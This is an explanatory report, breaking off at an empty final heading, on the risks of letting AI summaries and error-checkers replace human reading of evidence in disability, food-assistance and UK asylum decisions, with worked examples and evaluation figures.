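# Replacing human review of evidence and quality review with AI in government decision-making: risks and safeguards

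## What do human reviewers do in a government decision, and what does replacing them mean?

Government agencies decide millions of individual cases a year, including claims for disability benefits, asylum, unemployment pay and cover for medical treatment. Typically an official reads a file of evidence, settles the facts, applies the law and writes down reasons, and sometimes a second official checks the result. Agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, such as summarising the file, reading a scan or photograph, drafting the decision, or flagging errors in a draft that a person wrote. An official usually stays responsible for the outcome, but may not read the evidence. If nobody reads or checks the evidence, AI has replaced human review in practice, even if a person signs the decision.

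The disability programme of the United States Social Security Administration (SSA) shows the parts of a decision well because the agency has documented its steps in unusual detail. The agency processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. A successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus Medicare, a figure that Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) cite in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*.

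### One claim, from application to appeal

Ruth Keller, an invented claimant aged 46, lifted boxes in a warehouse for twenty years and now has a damaged lower back and depression. She applies for disability benefits through a local Social Security Administration (SSA) office, which checks the non-medical requirements, such as her work history, and sends her case to a state agency. Staff there first try to get evidence from her own doctors, and arrange an extra medical examination if that evidence is missing or insufficient, according to the SSA's *Disability Determination Process*.

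At this stage, a human reader mainly helps by noticing what is missing. Ruth's form mentions a pain clinic, but no records from the clinic have arrived, so somebody has to ask for them. Much of the gathering needs no AI. In *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* (Robles, 2026), an agency official says that a data exchange now delivers complete, structured records within seconds or minutes. But records also come by post and fax, and software has to read the scanned images and turn them into text. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Postal Service has used simple text recognition since 1965. If the software misreads a date or a dose, everyone who later works from the text will have the wrong information.

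Next, someone has to make sense of the evidence. One person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, about 80% of them unstructured, according to the *Phase One Report* (2025) by the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force on AI and disability benefits. The report also cites an estimate that half of such material repeats earlier visits. Suppose Ruth's file has 1,100 pages. An examiner reads it and builds a timeline that includes the injury, the scans, an operation that a surgeon proposed and Ruth put off, and a physical therapist's note on page 640 that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. Some state examiners already use IMAGEN, an SSA tool that organises medical records and highlights key evidence. A language model could write the whole summary.

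Then come the findings of fact. SSA officials laid out the five questions for adults in slides for the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), a workshop that the agency sponsored:

1. Is the claimant earning above a set limit, $1,690 a month in 2026 for most people?
2. Does she have a severe impairment that has lasted or will last at least twelve months, or that will probably end in death?
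3. Does it match, or equal in severity, an entry on a list of conditions that qualify by themselves?
4. If not, can she still do her old work?
5. Could she adjust to other work, given her age, education and experience?

The last two questions depend on Ruth's "residual functional capacity", the most she can still do in a work setting despite her limitations. The physical therapist's note on page 640 cannot establish that she has a back disorder, because that takes objective medical evidence from a physician or another source on a short list that excludes physical therapists. Once a physician's findings have established the disorder, adjudicators (the officials who decide) consider all relevant evidence, including the note, and someone who cannot sit for twenty minutes will struggle in most desk jobs. The same line in the file therefore does not help with question 2 but may decide question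 5, so a reader has to know which question is open to judge its value. An agency could use AI at this point to interpret Ruth's spinal scan or to draft a preliminary finding for an adjudicator to approve.

In most states, a disability examiner and a medical or psychological expert make the first decision together, according to the Social Security Administration (2016). If they deny Ruth's claim and a second state team denies it on reconsideration, she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who looks at the case afresh, may take new evidence and can question her directly. The Social Security Administration's *The decision of an administrative law judge* (1980), a regulation still in force, requires the judge to base the decision on the preponderance of the evidence in the record (what is more likely than not) and to give findings and reasons in writing.

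A decision writer often drafts the judge's decision. Glaze and colleagues describe an assembly line in which the judge prepares instructions, the writer turns them into a draft, and the judge reviews it. The Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions*, updated in October 2026, make the judge solely responsible for investigating the facts, analysing the evidence and making every finding. Before drafting begins, the judge must have assessed Ruth's capacity function by function, cited specific evidence for each limit, and evaluated every medical opinion in the file. This work is tedious, but that is part of its value, because a judge who has to cite evidence for a limit finds out whether there is any. An AI that drafts from these instructions takes over the writer's job, while one that drafts directly from the file also takes over much of the judge's work.

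Quality review, a check by someone other than the author, can happen before or after the decision goes out. SSA has long used software for this. Its Insight tool, which reached all hearing offices in late 2018, checks a draft for roughly 30 kinds of problem. It would catch a draft that applied an age rule for older workers to Ruth, since it can compare the rule with her date of birth. As Glaze and colleagues describe it, Insight works from the text of the decision and structured case data, not the medical evidence, so it would pass an otherwise sound decision that leaves out page 640. Human reviewers can miss evidence too. The National Academy of Social Insurance points out that SSA's reviews of state decisions rest on the file that the examiner assembled. If nobody requested the pain clinic's records, the reviewer won't see them.

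Ruth's last appeal inside the agency is to the Appeals Council, and after that she can go to a federal court. An appeal gives the case a new reader, and new readers change some results. The task force estimates that 48% of the first-level denials that claimants appeal end in approval. A new reader helps less if they start from the same AI summary as the previous one.

### How a language model summarises and drafts

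A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text by having it predict the next piece and adjusting its internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely. Further training gets it to follow instructions. To summarise Ruth's file, the software gives the model the file's text and an instruction such as "summarise the evidence on this claimant's ability to work". The model calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary ends. It drafts a decision the same way, with the judge's instructions and a template in the input.

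The program does not list every fact in the file and check each one off during that process unless engineers add such a step. The model includes the note on page 640 in its summary if its training makes that likely, and a good model often will. The best current models can process a whole file of this length and give page references. Engineers can also have a second model compare the summary with the file. These measures reduce mistakes but can't rule them out, because the page references and the comparison are also predictions.

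A fixed rule, such as "If the claimant is under 50, flag any use of the rules for older workers", gives the same answer every time, and a programmer can point to the line of code responsible. But fixed rules can't catch a problem that nobody thought to write a rule about. A search tool returns only passages that are in the file, with their location, though it may miss "unable to remain seated" when an examiner searches for "sitting".

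SSA's established tools mostly sit closer to rules and search than to language models. Insight combines rules with fairly simple machine learning. Another model scores new applications against historical data from millions of earlier forms to pick out likely approvals for fast handling, according to an inventory from the Social Security Administration (2024). This is changing. The agency told the task force that it might use generative AI to help write decisions, and the Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), issued in August, asks for comments on a strategy that includes "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out a chain of steps by themselves. (Anyone who looks this up should know that the Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* page uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.)

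### Omission, fabrication, precision and recall

An omission is a fact in the record that matters to the decision but is missing from the AI's output, as when the summary of Ruth's file leaves out the twenty-minute limit. A fabrication is a statement in the output that the record does not support, such as a claim that surgery relieved her pain when she never had the operation. Omissions are harder to find. An official can check a suspicious sentence by looking for the page that supports it, but has to read the file to find an omission, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

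For tools that flag errors, two measures matter. Recall is the share of all real errors that the tool flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really contain an error. Suppose an office produces 1,000 draft decisions, 50 of which contain an error, and runs them all through a checker:

| | Contains an error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
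| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If supervisors read only the flagged drafts and correct every error in them, they read 135 drafts instead of 1,000, and ten wrong decisions still go out among the 865 unread drafts. That is far better than no review. Whether it is better than having people read all 1,000 depends on how many of the 50 errors they would have caught. The office can know there were 50 errors only if someone has also carefully read the unflagged drafts, or at least a random sample of them.

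The harm from low precision depends on what happens to flagged cases. SSA once used a model to move probable approvals forward in the hearing queue. Officials told Glaze and colleagues that it marked 10% of cases as likely approvals, although on average only 2.5 to 3% ended fully in the claimant's favour. If those figures describe the same pool of cases, at most about three in ten marked cases could have ended that way. These errors left the queue imperfectly sorted. The same precision in a tool that accuses people of fraud would do far more serious harm, because most of its accusations would be false.

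### Degrees of replacement

At the lightest degree of replacement, the adjudicator reads all 1,100 pages of Ruth's file, including page 640, and uses the AI's summary as a table of contents. The summary may still affect what the adjudicator pays attention to.

In a further step towards replacement, the adjudicator reads a four-page AI summary instead of the file and opens the file only when something in the summary looks odd. Ruth's case still has a named human decision-maker, and the agency can truthfully report a "human in the loop", a rule that a person must approve the output before it takes effect. But if the summary leaves out evidence, nothing looks odd, so the adjudicator has no reason to open the file.

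A further step is to send decisions out without anyone reading each one, while staff check a sample. Martin and colleagues recommend regular random samples of AI outputs, an approach known as "human alongside the loop", to monitor a system and keep expertise inside the agency. Sampling is sound for those purposes, but it protects individuals poorly if it is the only human review. A random sample of 50 from the 1,000 drafts above would contain, on average, two or three of the 50 errors. The agency would learn roughly how often it errs, but the sample wouldn't directly help the other claimants with wrong decisions.

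In the most extreme cases, no human checks the system's decisions. Martin and colleagues write that Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits falsely accused thousands of recipients of fraud, and that some reported fines as high as $100,000.

One case can involve several of these degrees at once. For example, a judge may review every word of an AI draft without opening the evidence behind it.

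### How an "aid" comes to replace the reader

Agencies nearly always describe these systems as help for staff. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal programme helping to pay for improvements to IMAGEN, titled its page on the work *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. Department of Veterans Affairs officials gave a similar assurance in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026), while a congresswoman said that some of the department's employees report incorrect information from the claims technology. Such descriptions can be sincere and accurate about the design. Insight, for example, displays a reminder that its alerts are only a starting point for staff's own analysis. But staff may not use a tool as designed when they are busy.

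The most obvious reason is time. At one minute a page, Ruth's file takes more than eighteen hours to read. If managers expect an examiner to close several cases a day because the summary saves time, they have in effect decided that nobody will read the file, whatever the manual requires, though some examiners surely skimmed files before there was any AI. The task force expects human review to weaken gradually and warns of "only a token human role". Staff test a new tool carefully at first, then come to trust it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows with the backlog.

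A tool can also influence a decision by what it doesn't show. Suppose that software highlights only evidence in favour of approval and finds none in Ruth's file. The examiner may take the lack of highlights as a reason to deny, even though the software made no recommendation. The task force raises this possibility and says that nobody knows how many claims fail for lack of positive evidence. SSA acted on a related concern when it withheld the queue model's predictions from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing the outcome.

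Martin and colleagues would object to treating all of this as replacement. They rank nine uses of AI by probable influence on the result, from basic process automation up to fully automatic decisions, and put summarising third from the bottom and error-checking fourth. They argue that heavy safeguards on such modest tools would block improvements to systems that already fail people through delay and error. They are right that a tool which finds documents does not need the same controls as one that denies benefits. But ranking by type of tool is a weakness, because the same summarising tool has little influence when the adjudicator goes on to read the file and a great deal when the adjudicator does not. Martin and colleagues partly accept this when they ask agencies to evaluate the person and the machine together.

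SSA's October 2026 instruction forbids judges to delegate the analysis of evidence to decision writers, but it does not mention AI. A judge could therefore take the facts of Ruth's case from an AI summary without breaking this rule, even though no person may have read page 640.

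## How reliable is the human review that AI would replace?

An examiner who does read page 640 of Ruth's file can still get her case wrong. Nobody knows exactly how often examiners make such mistakes, because agencies have no definitive record of the right decisions. They can only compare an examiner's decision with a second person's opinion, usually that of an auditor who re-examines a sample of decisions or a judge who hears an appeal. Published error rates depend heavily on what that second person was looking for.

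### What counts as an error

Magesh, Martin and colleagues write in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) that 44% of denials are incorrect in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme once known as food stamps. The number comes from an official audit, but the audit's count includes much more than incorrect denials.

States run SNAP under the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and the audit covers cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended a household's benefits. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, a case counts as an error if the state took at least one inaccurate or procedurally incorrect step. In fiscal 2023 the overall error rate was 44.5%, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases. In roughly six out of ten cases that counted as errors, the auditors found faults such as wrong or unclear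 notices, missed deadlines and mishandled requests for documents, but did not find the decision inaccurate.

A bad notice still does harm, because a household that can't tell why it lost its benefits will struggle to contest the loss. But the difference between a bad notice and a wrong decision matters when comparing human review with AI, because software that only sent clear notices on time could cut the headline error rate considerably without improving any decisions.

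The national rate was 23% in fiscal 2016 and 43.81% in fiscal 2024. The *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (NCDHHS, 2025) puts it at 38.52% for part of fiscal 2025, based on preliminary figures reported by the states. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) overstates the problem when it reads a rate above 50% as meaning that a state wrongfully denied or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. FRAC also points out that the audit misses an error that occurs when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview and the state records a proper denial for "failure to complete interview".

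Magesh and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 20 to 40% for the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system. They cite this range without defining error, so it is weak evidence of how often the decisions themselves were wrong.

In British asylum cases, the second opinion comes from a tribunal, whose judges allowed 39.5% of the appeals they decided in 2025, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Overview of statistical practice*. This figure does not measure the error rate of the Home Office, the interior ministry that makes the first decision, because appeals come only from people who were refused, they may bring new evidence, and conditions in their home country may have changed. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* provides a better measure by following everyone who claimed in a given year. For each year of claim from 2007 to 2022, the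 share with permission to stay was 8 to 29 percentage points higher at the latest decision than at the first.

The Home Office's own reviewers find far fewer errors. They score a sample of decisions from 1 to 5 and count only a 5 as incorrect, although they also send decisions that score 3 or 4 back for correction. In each of the last two years of published results, 6% scored a 5. The newsletter post *A quick one from me on the stats* calls this "unrealistically generous", given how many refusals are overturned on appeal.

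The gap is smaller than it looks, because the two percentages have different denominators. About 59 of every 100 first decisions in 2025 were refusals. The legal website Free Movement reports 75,354 people refused asylum in the year to September 2025 and 57,184 appeals received, or roughly three appeals for every four refusals. About half of concluded appeals reach a ruling, and claimants win 39% of those. At these rates, the tribunal overturns roughly eight or nine of the original 100 decisions. But another 37% of appeals end because one side withdraws, and the government does not publish the reasons. If the Home Office withdrew from many of those cases, its reviewers are missing many wrong refusals.

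### How much depends on who decides

Differences between adjudicators' approval rates can also be used to estimate a minimum error rate, without an auditor. Suppose two judges are randomly assigned cases from the same pool, and one approves 70% while the other approves 40%. Ruth's chances would depend heavily on which judge she got. If every case has one right answer, the two judges' error rates add up to at least 30%, so they average at least 15%, whichever judge is more accurate.

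Those percentages are invented, but real decisions show the same pattern. Glaze and colleagues cite a 1978 study that found wide disparities between SSA judges, apparently because of subjective factors, and report that such disparities continue. They blame insufficient training, loosely written policy, the lack of a clear standard of quality, and shortcuts. SSA's appeals staff found that nearly all errors were inadvertent, and probably came from adjudicators skipping steps that usually made no difference to the result. Magesh and colleagues use "benefits roulette" to describe systems in which the choice of adjudicator may matter more than the facts.

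The rate also varies by state. In the fiscal 2024 SNAP audit, it was 18.40% in Idaho and 82.30% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table of state results. Both states are subject to the same federal requirements, although their caseloads differ.

### The cost of waiting

Glaze and colleagues report that nearly 110,000 applicants for US disability benefits died between 2008 and 2019 before they received a final decision. Most claimants who appealed in that period waited more than a year. Some of those who died would have lost their cases, but those who were entitled to benefits spent the end of their lives without them. The delay did not necessarily cause the deaths, since seriously ill people die at higher rates anyway.

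Between the end of fiscal 2010 and the end of fiscal 2016, the average time for a disability hearing rose from 426 to 543 days and the queue grew from about 705,000 cases to 1.12 million, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). SSA has since reported a 30% cut in its backlog of disability claims, so these are not current waits. Veterans' disability appeals took even longer, averaging five to seven years as of 2017, and Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 7% of these veterans died waiting.

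In Britain the queue is still growing. The number of open asylum and related cases at the tribunal rose from 6,319 in June 2022 to 87,450 in March 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?*

Human review also slows down badly when demand surges. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes US unemployment offices during the pandemic, when claims reached as much as 33 times the normal volume. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff, but it increased its staff by only 42%. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants nationally waited over a month for money.

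Faster reading would shorten only part of the delay. An unemployment adjudicator may wait weeks for a worker and an employer to answer questions, and a disability claimant waits for clinics to send records and for a hearing date. The delay figures don't separate reading time from time spent waiting for others.

### How much human quality review catches

Few decisions are checked before they take effect. SSA reviews a random selection of favourable hearing decisions before it pays the claimant. The Inspector General found that this review covered 1.6% of favourable hearing decisions in fiscal 2014 and 2015. It can stop a wrong payment, but it doesn't help a claimant like Ruth if the judge wrongly turns her down. She can appeal, and SSA also samples decisions that nobody appealed.

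SNAP also gives states a stronger incentive to avoid payment errors than wrongful denials. States face financial penalties based on their payment error rate, which measures benefits paid in the wrong amount and was 10.62% in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026). From October 2027, most states will have to pay 5 to 15% of benefit costs, depending on that rate. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) points out that the rate excludes wrongful denials, which carry no comparable penalty. A state that denied everyone would have a payment error rate of zero, so an agency that tuned an AI system to this measure would be training it to deny benefits.

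The best evidence on whether quality review works comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides veterans' disputes over benefits. Between 2003 and 2016, the board picked 5 to 10% of its judges' draft opinions at random and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before it was issued. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases that the higher court sent back.

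Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike except for the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared what happened to the two groups afterwards, using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases. One of the four researchers, David Ames, was a former chief of the quality review office. They found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and their estimates were precise enough to detect a large effect. The small share of drafts under review can't explain this result, because the study compared reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones.

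Drawing on internal records, they attribute this to a conflict between the programme's two goals. The board used "accuracy" as a performance measure, and meeting that target was at odds with correcting errors because each error the attorneys recorded would lower the score. Their companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, describes years of stop-and-start quality assurance at three federal agencies as they tried to balance quantity against quality.

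This evidence comes from one programme at one agency and does not show that checking is useless, but it means that an agency that gives up human quality review may lose less than the name suggests.

### Why AI might need only to beat the existing system

These figures support a serious argument for replacing human review with AI. People who are entitled to benefits already get wrong answers, late, from a process in which outcomes depend partly on chance and second checks are rare. Claimants would be better off with an AI system that made as many mistakes as examiners do but finished in a day. If it made fewer, keeping the examiners would mean choosing more wrong decisions. It can process all 1,100 pages of Ruth's file at four on a Friday afternoon. It can also check every draft, whereas SSA's reviewers checked only one in sixty favourable decisions. An agency can test it on thousands of closed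 cases before using it on live ones, which no agency can do with a new recruit.

In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues argue that agencies need benchmarks to tell whether a person or an automated system poses the greater "risk of an erroneous deprivation", a phrase from the Supreme Court's test for fair procedure. They want technology to assist civil servants rather than replace them, but their benchmarks could support replacement if a system performed better alone than with an official.

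Human performance can improve, so the existing system is a weak baseline for judging AI. Staff at SSA's Appeals Council raised their output from 94 cases per person in fiscal 2009 to 161 in fiscal 2017, though these figures don't measure accuracy. Most of the increase came before the agency introduced its Insight software, through performance standards, reorganised work and better training. In a Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues, staff with AI assistance did better than the historical record but no better than a control group who worked without it. An agency that compares a well-funded AI project with an understaffed office learns little about how much the office would have improved with the same money.

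### When one error repeats

The other reply is that different examiners make different mistakes, so a claimant who appeals gets a new reader who will probably not repeat the first one's error. A single AI system that undervalues physical therapists' notes will do so in every file, including on appeal if the agency uses the same system there.

Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which dates from 2013, is the standard example of how an automated system can do more damage than any single careless examiner could. Ho, Martin and colleagues cite nearly 40,000 fraud accusations with an error rate of 93%, which would mean about 37,000 were false. Magesh and colleagues put the number of false accusations at more than 20,000.

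A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter when an AI repeats its first decision on appeal. Suppose 1,000 claimants are all entitled to benefits, and human reviewers wrongly deny 10% of them while the AI wrongly denies only 5%. A person who hears an appeal wrongly denies 10% of entitled claimants, whoever made the first decision, while the same AI gives the same answer again.

| First decision | Appeal | Still wrongly denied if everyone appeals | If half appeal |
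|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Different person | 10 | 55 |
| AI | Same AI | 50 | 50 |
| AI | Person who reads the file | 5 | about 28 |

If everyone appeals, the AI system leaves five times as many people wrongly denied as the all-human system, even though the AI makes half as many mistakes. If only half appeal, the AI system leaves slightly fewer people wrongly denied. In both cases, the best arrangement is for an AI to make the first decision and for a person who reads the file to decide any appeal.

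The table overstates the reliability of human reviewers because it assumes that their errors are independent. Examiners share training, manuals and shortcuts, and they often work from the same file with the same records missing. A rate of 82.30% in Georgia is unlikely to result from unrelated errors. Appeals are also slow to correct mistakes when tens of thousands of people are waiting.

An advantage of repeated errors is that engineers can correct them everywhere at once, but someone has to notice them first. With human adjudicators, disagreement is often the warning sign, as when two judges with similar cases approve very different shares of them. A single AI system could remove that disparity and still be wrong about every claimant whose best evidence is a physical therapist's note.

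## What is lost when officials read an AI summary instead of the evidence?

Asylum claimants often have few documents, so their interview with an official tends to be the main evidence. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. In April 2026 the UK Home Office gave all its asylum caseworkers Asylum Case Summarisation, a tool that uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript. They already had Asylum Policy Search, which answers questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, and much of what the public knows about the tools in live use comes from its work with two members of Parliament.

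### A pilot without the bad summaries

The Home Office tested the summariser in 2024 in two units, chosen because they were available. In May and June, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and a comparison group of 15 worked without them. In September and October, the groups numbered 45 and 15. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports 334 cases logged with the tool and 95 without. Based on times that caseworkers reported themselves, reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less on average with a summary, which implies a drop from roughly 72 minutes to 49.

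Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase, a response rate of 43%. The second survey drew six replies, which the evaluators left out. Among the 26, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Ministers and critics both quote the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

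The evaluators also concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers used Calibre, the department's quality assurance system, to assess a sample of decisions from each group, and found a similar share acceptable in both. None of the faults they recorded had to do with the tool.

But before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read them all and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore compared decisions made with vetted summaries to decisions made without summaries. Suppose good summaries do no harm and bad ones lead to a wrong refusal half the time. The pilot would still have shown no effect on quality, because caseworkers never saw the bad summaries. In live use without vetting, bad summaries would lead to 45 wrong refusals per thousand claimants.

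The pilot was also too small to detect moderate harm. Across the service, reviewers scored about 7% of sampled decisions as wrong in the year that included the pilot. Even if they had checked all 429 logged cases, a rise to 12% among the tool's users could easily have been due to chance. They checked only a sample, and the evaluation does not give its size. A member of the public asked the department for further material on the evaluation. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over access to official information, allowed the department to withhold it, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

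Calibre scores are a weak measure. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined them in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). Senior caseworkers are supposed to re-check the work of the specialists who assess quality. In the year to March 2025, they rated only 28% of the specialists' assessments of decisions satisfactory. For a later twelve-month period, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met the standard, the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures.

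None of the eleven caseworkers interviewed after the second phase thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak reassurance, since someone who had unknowingly relied on an incomplete summary would say the same. The evaluators were fairly frank about these limits and recommended fixing the tool's known faults before a full rollout and evaluating it again afterwards on a larger scale.

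### Live use since April 2026

In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked how accurate the asylum tools were. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, gave the pilot's 9% figure in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). Eight days later, with the summariser now in operation, he answered a question about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the department was setting up ways to evaluate the tool and collect feedback. He did not mention vetting summaries before use, the safeguard used in the pilot.

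*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes figures since released in freedom of information responses. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout, of which 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate probably lies between 17% and 28%. The figures do not explain the other 19 summaries. If those checks were unfinished, the failure rate among the 184 completed checks was 24%.

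Summaries that fail, or that a checker flags for another reason, go to a second review. Of the 56 summaries reviewed again, 30 failed. Open Rights Group counts this as 15% of the whole sample, which is also well above the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If all 45 initial failures went to the second review, at least 15 of them did not fail again, so specialists seem to disagree fairly often about whether a summary is fit to use.

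The Home Office's public position has not changed. A spokesperson told the magazine WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The spokesperson also said that the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

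### How a summary can pass with the main fact missing

A summary can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. For example, a hypothetical asylum claimant, Yusuf, says in his interview that police arrested him at a demonstration, held him for two days and released him without charge, and that he left the country a year later. On page 41 of the transcript, he adds that officers came to his sister's flat last month with a warrant in his name. A summary that included the arrest, release and departure but omitted the warrant would suggest that the police had lost interest in him, and an asylum claim depends largely on what would happen to the person if they went back.

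Specialists mark the summaries on a form with five criteria. Illingworth reports that, as the Home Office explained in September 2026, a summary fails if the specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score does not fail the summary.

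Yusuf's summary would score badly on relevance and well on consistency. It could fail only if the specialist decided that it was no use for orientation, and a correct outline of the arrest, the release and the departure is of some use for that. So the 22% failure rate does not measure how often the tool leaves out important facts, and some of the 139 summaries that passed may have left them out. The Home Office has not published the relevance scores, which would be a better guide to the risk to claimants than the failure rate is.

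This also complicates the comparison with the pilot. In 2024, the specialists removed summaries for missing information as well as for inaccuracy, but missing information alone no longer fails a summary. A narrower test would normally produce fewer failures, but this one produced more. The specialists may have become stricter, the live caseload may include harder interviews than the two pilot units handled, or the tool may have changed.

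This form of summary can reasonably be defended as a way for caseworkers to get their bearings, but only if they then read the whole transcript. If they do, they will come across the warrant on page 41, and its absence from the summary does little harm.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

Ministers say the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers read all the evidence. Illingworth argues that these claims conflict, because the pilot measured the time saved on reviewing the transcript. The tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. For someone who reads at a steady pace, a 32% saving on a 50-page transcript is equivalent to 16 pages.

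The Home Office could answer that people read faster when they know what is coming, and that many caseworkers are refreshing their memory of a case. Some pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. In the inspectorate's survey of July 2025, 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews the claimant also decides the claim. An official who heard Yusuf describe the warrant may well remember it. But Tuckett also found that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about eleven months, so some claims will pass to officials who did not interview the claimant.

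Even when officials save time by reading the evidence faster, they are more likely to miss whatever the summary left out. A caseworker who already thinks that Yusuf's dealings with the police ended with his release has less reason to read page 41 carefully.

The pilot's summaries gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the trial technically simple. Some users said this was why they saved little time. They presumably checked the summaries against the transcript and had to search for each passage. If so, the 23-minute average combines small savings for users who checked the summaries with large savings for users who trusted them. The Home Office did not publish how much the time saved varied between users.

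*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for the tools' suspension, states that caseworkers have no duty to compare the summary with the transcript. This is compatible with Norris's statement that they must read all the evidence, because reading the evidence and checking the summary against it are separate duties. The department's monthly quality check covers caseworkers' reading of the evidence but not the summary itself.

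It is not clear that the saved minutes have sped up the asylum system. Open Rights Group calculates that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. The tool didn't necessarily cause either change. The number of people waiting for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, so caseworkers may have had fewer claims to decide, and changes in staffing and priorities can also affect both figures. But a saving of 23 minutes is small compared with a wait of weeks or months.

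### Why caseworkers rarely notice an omission

A summary of Yusuf's interview might contain twenty statements. If each had a page reference, a caseworker could quickly check them all for fabrications by looking up the pages. To check for omissions, the caseworker has to read the whole transcript alongside the summary, which takes at least the original 72 minutes, so the summary saves no time. An agency that wants to save time and still check properly for omissions therefore needs another way to do the checking.

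Fabrications are also easier than omissions for other people to detect. In one British case, officials refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child based on an official note saying that they could safely return to Morocco. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed (Betty de G., 2026, *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*). Whether a person or a program invented it, the refusal relied on a document that somebody could ask to see. If a caseworker refused Yusuf because the summary left out the warrant, the refusal letter would not mention a warrant. Yusuf would notice the omission at once if he saw the summary, but claimants don't see it, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI has produced one.

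The Home Office's feedback inbox suggests that few omissions come to light. Caseworkers can use it to report bad summaries, and it received seven reports in four months. Specialists who checked 203 summaries found 45 failures. Illingworth is right that voluntary channels always under-report, and some caseworkers may have recognised a poor summary and ignored it. Still, the department cannot rely on caseworkers' complaints to judge how well the tool performs.

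A summary can also leave out evidence of how the interview was conducted. Since 2023 the Home Office has limited most asylum interviews to about two hours, with some extensions, and more than three-quarters of surveyed caseworkers said this was not long enough. Tuckett's inspectors found that some interviewers asked claimants to keep their answers short and did not properly explore important facts. If Yusuf starts to explain how his sister knows about the warrant and the interviewer moves on, a careful reader of the transcript can see why his account lacks detail and arrange another interview. A summary may record only that he gave few details about the warrant, which makes him sound evasive.

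Caseworkers who read every page can still miss important facts. The inspectors examined 102 case files, all from before the summariser's rollout, and found officials who recorded and assessed relevant facts poorly. A tired caseworker who reads 50 pages at the end of the day may miss the warrant, and a good summary would put it in front of them. A useful test would compare the important facts that caseworkers miss with a summary and without one, but the pilot did not measure either.

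### Summaries of summaries

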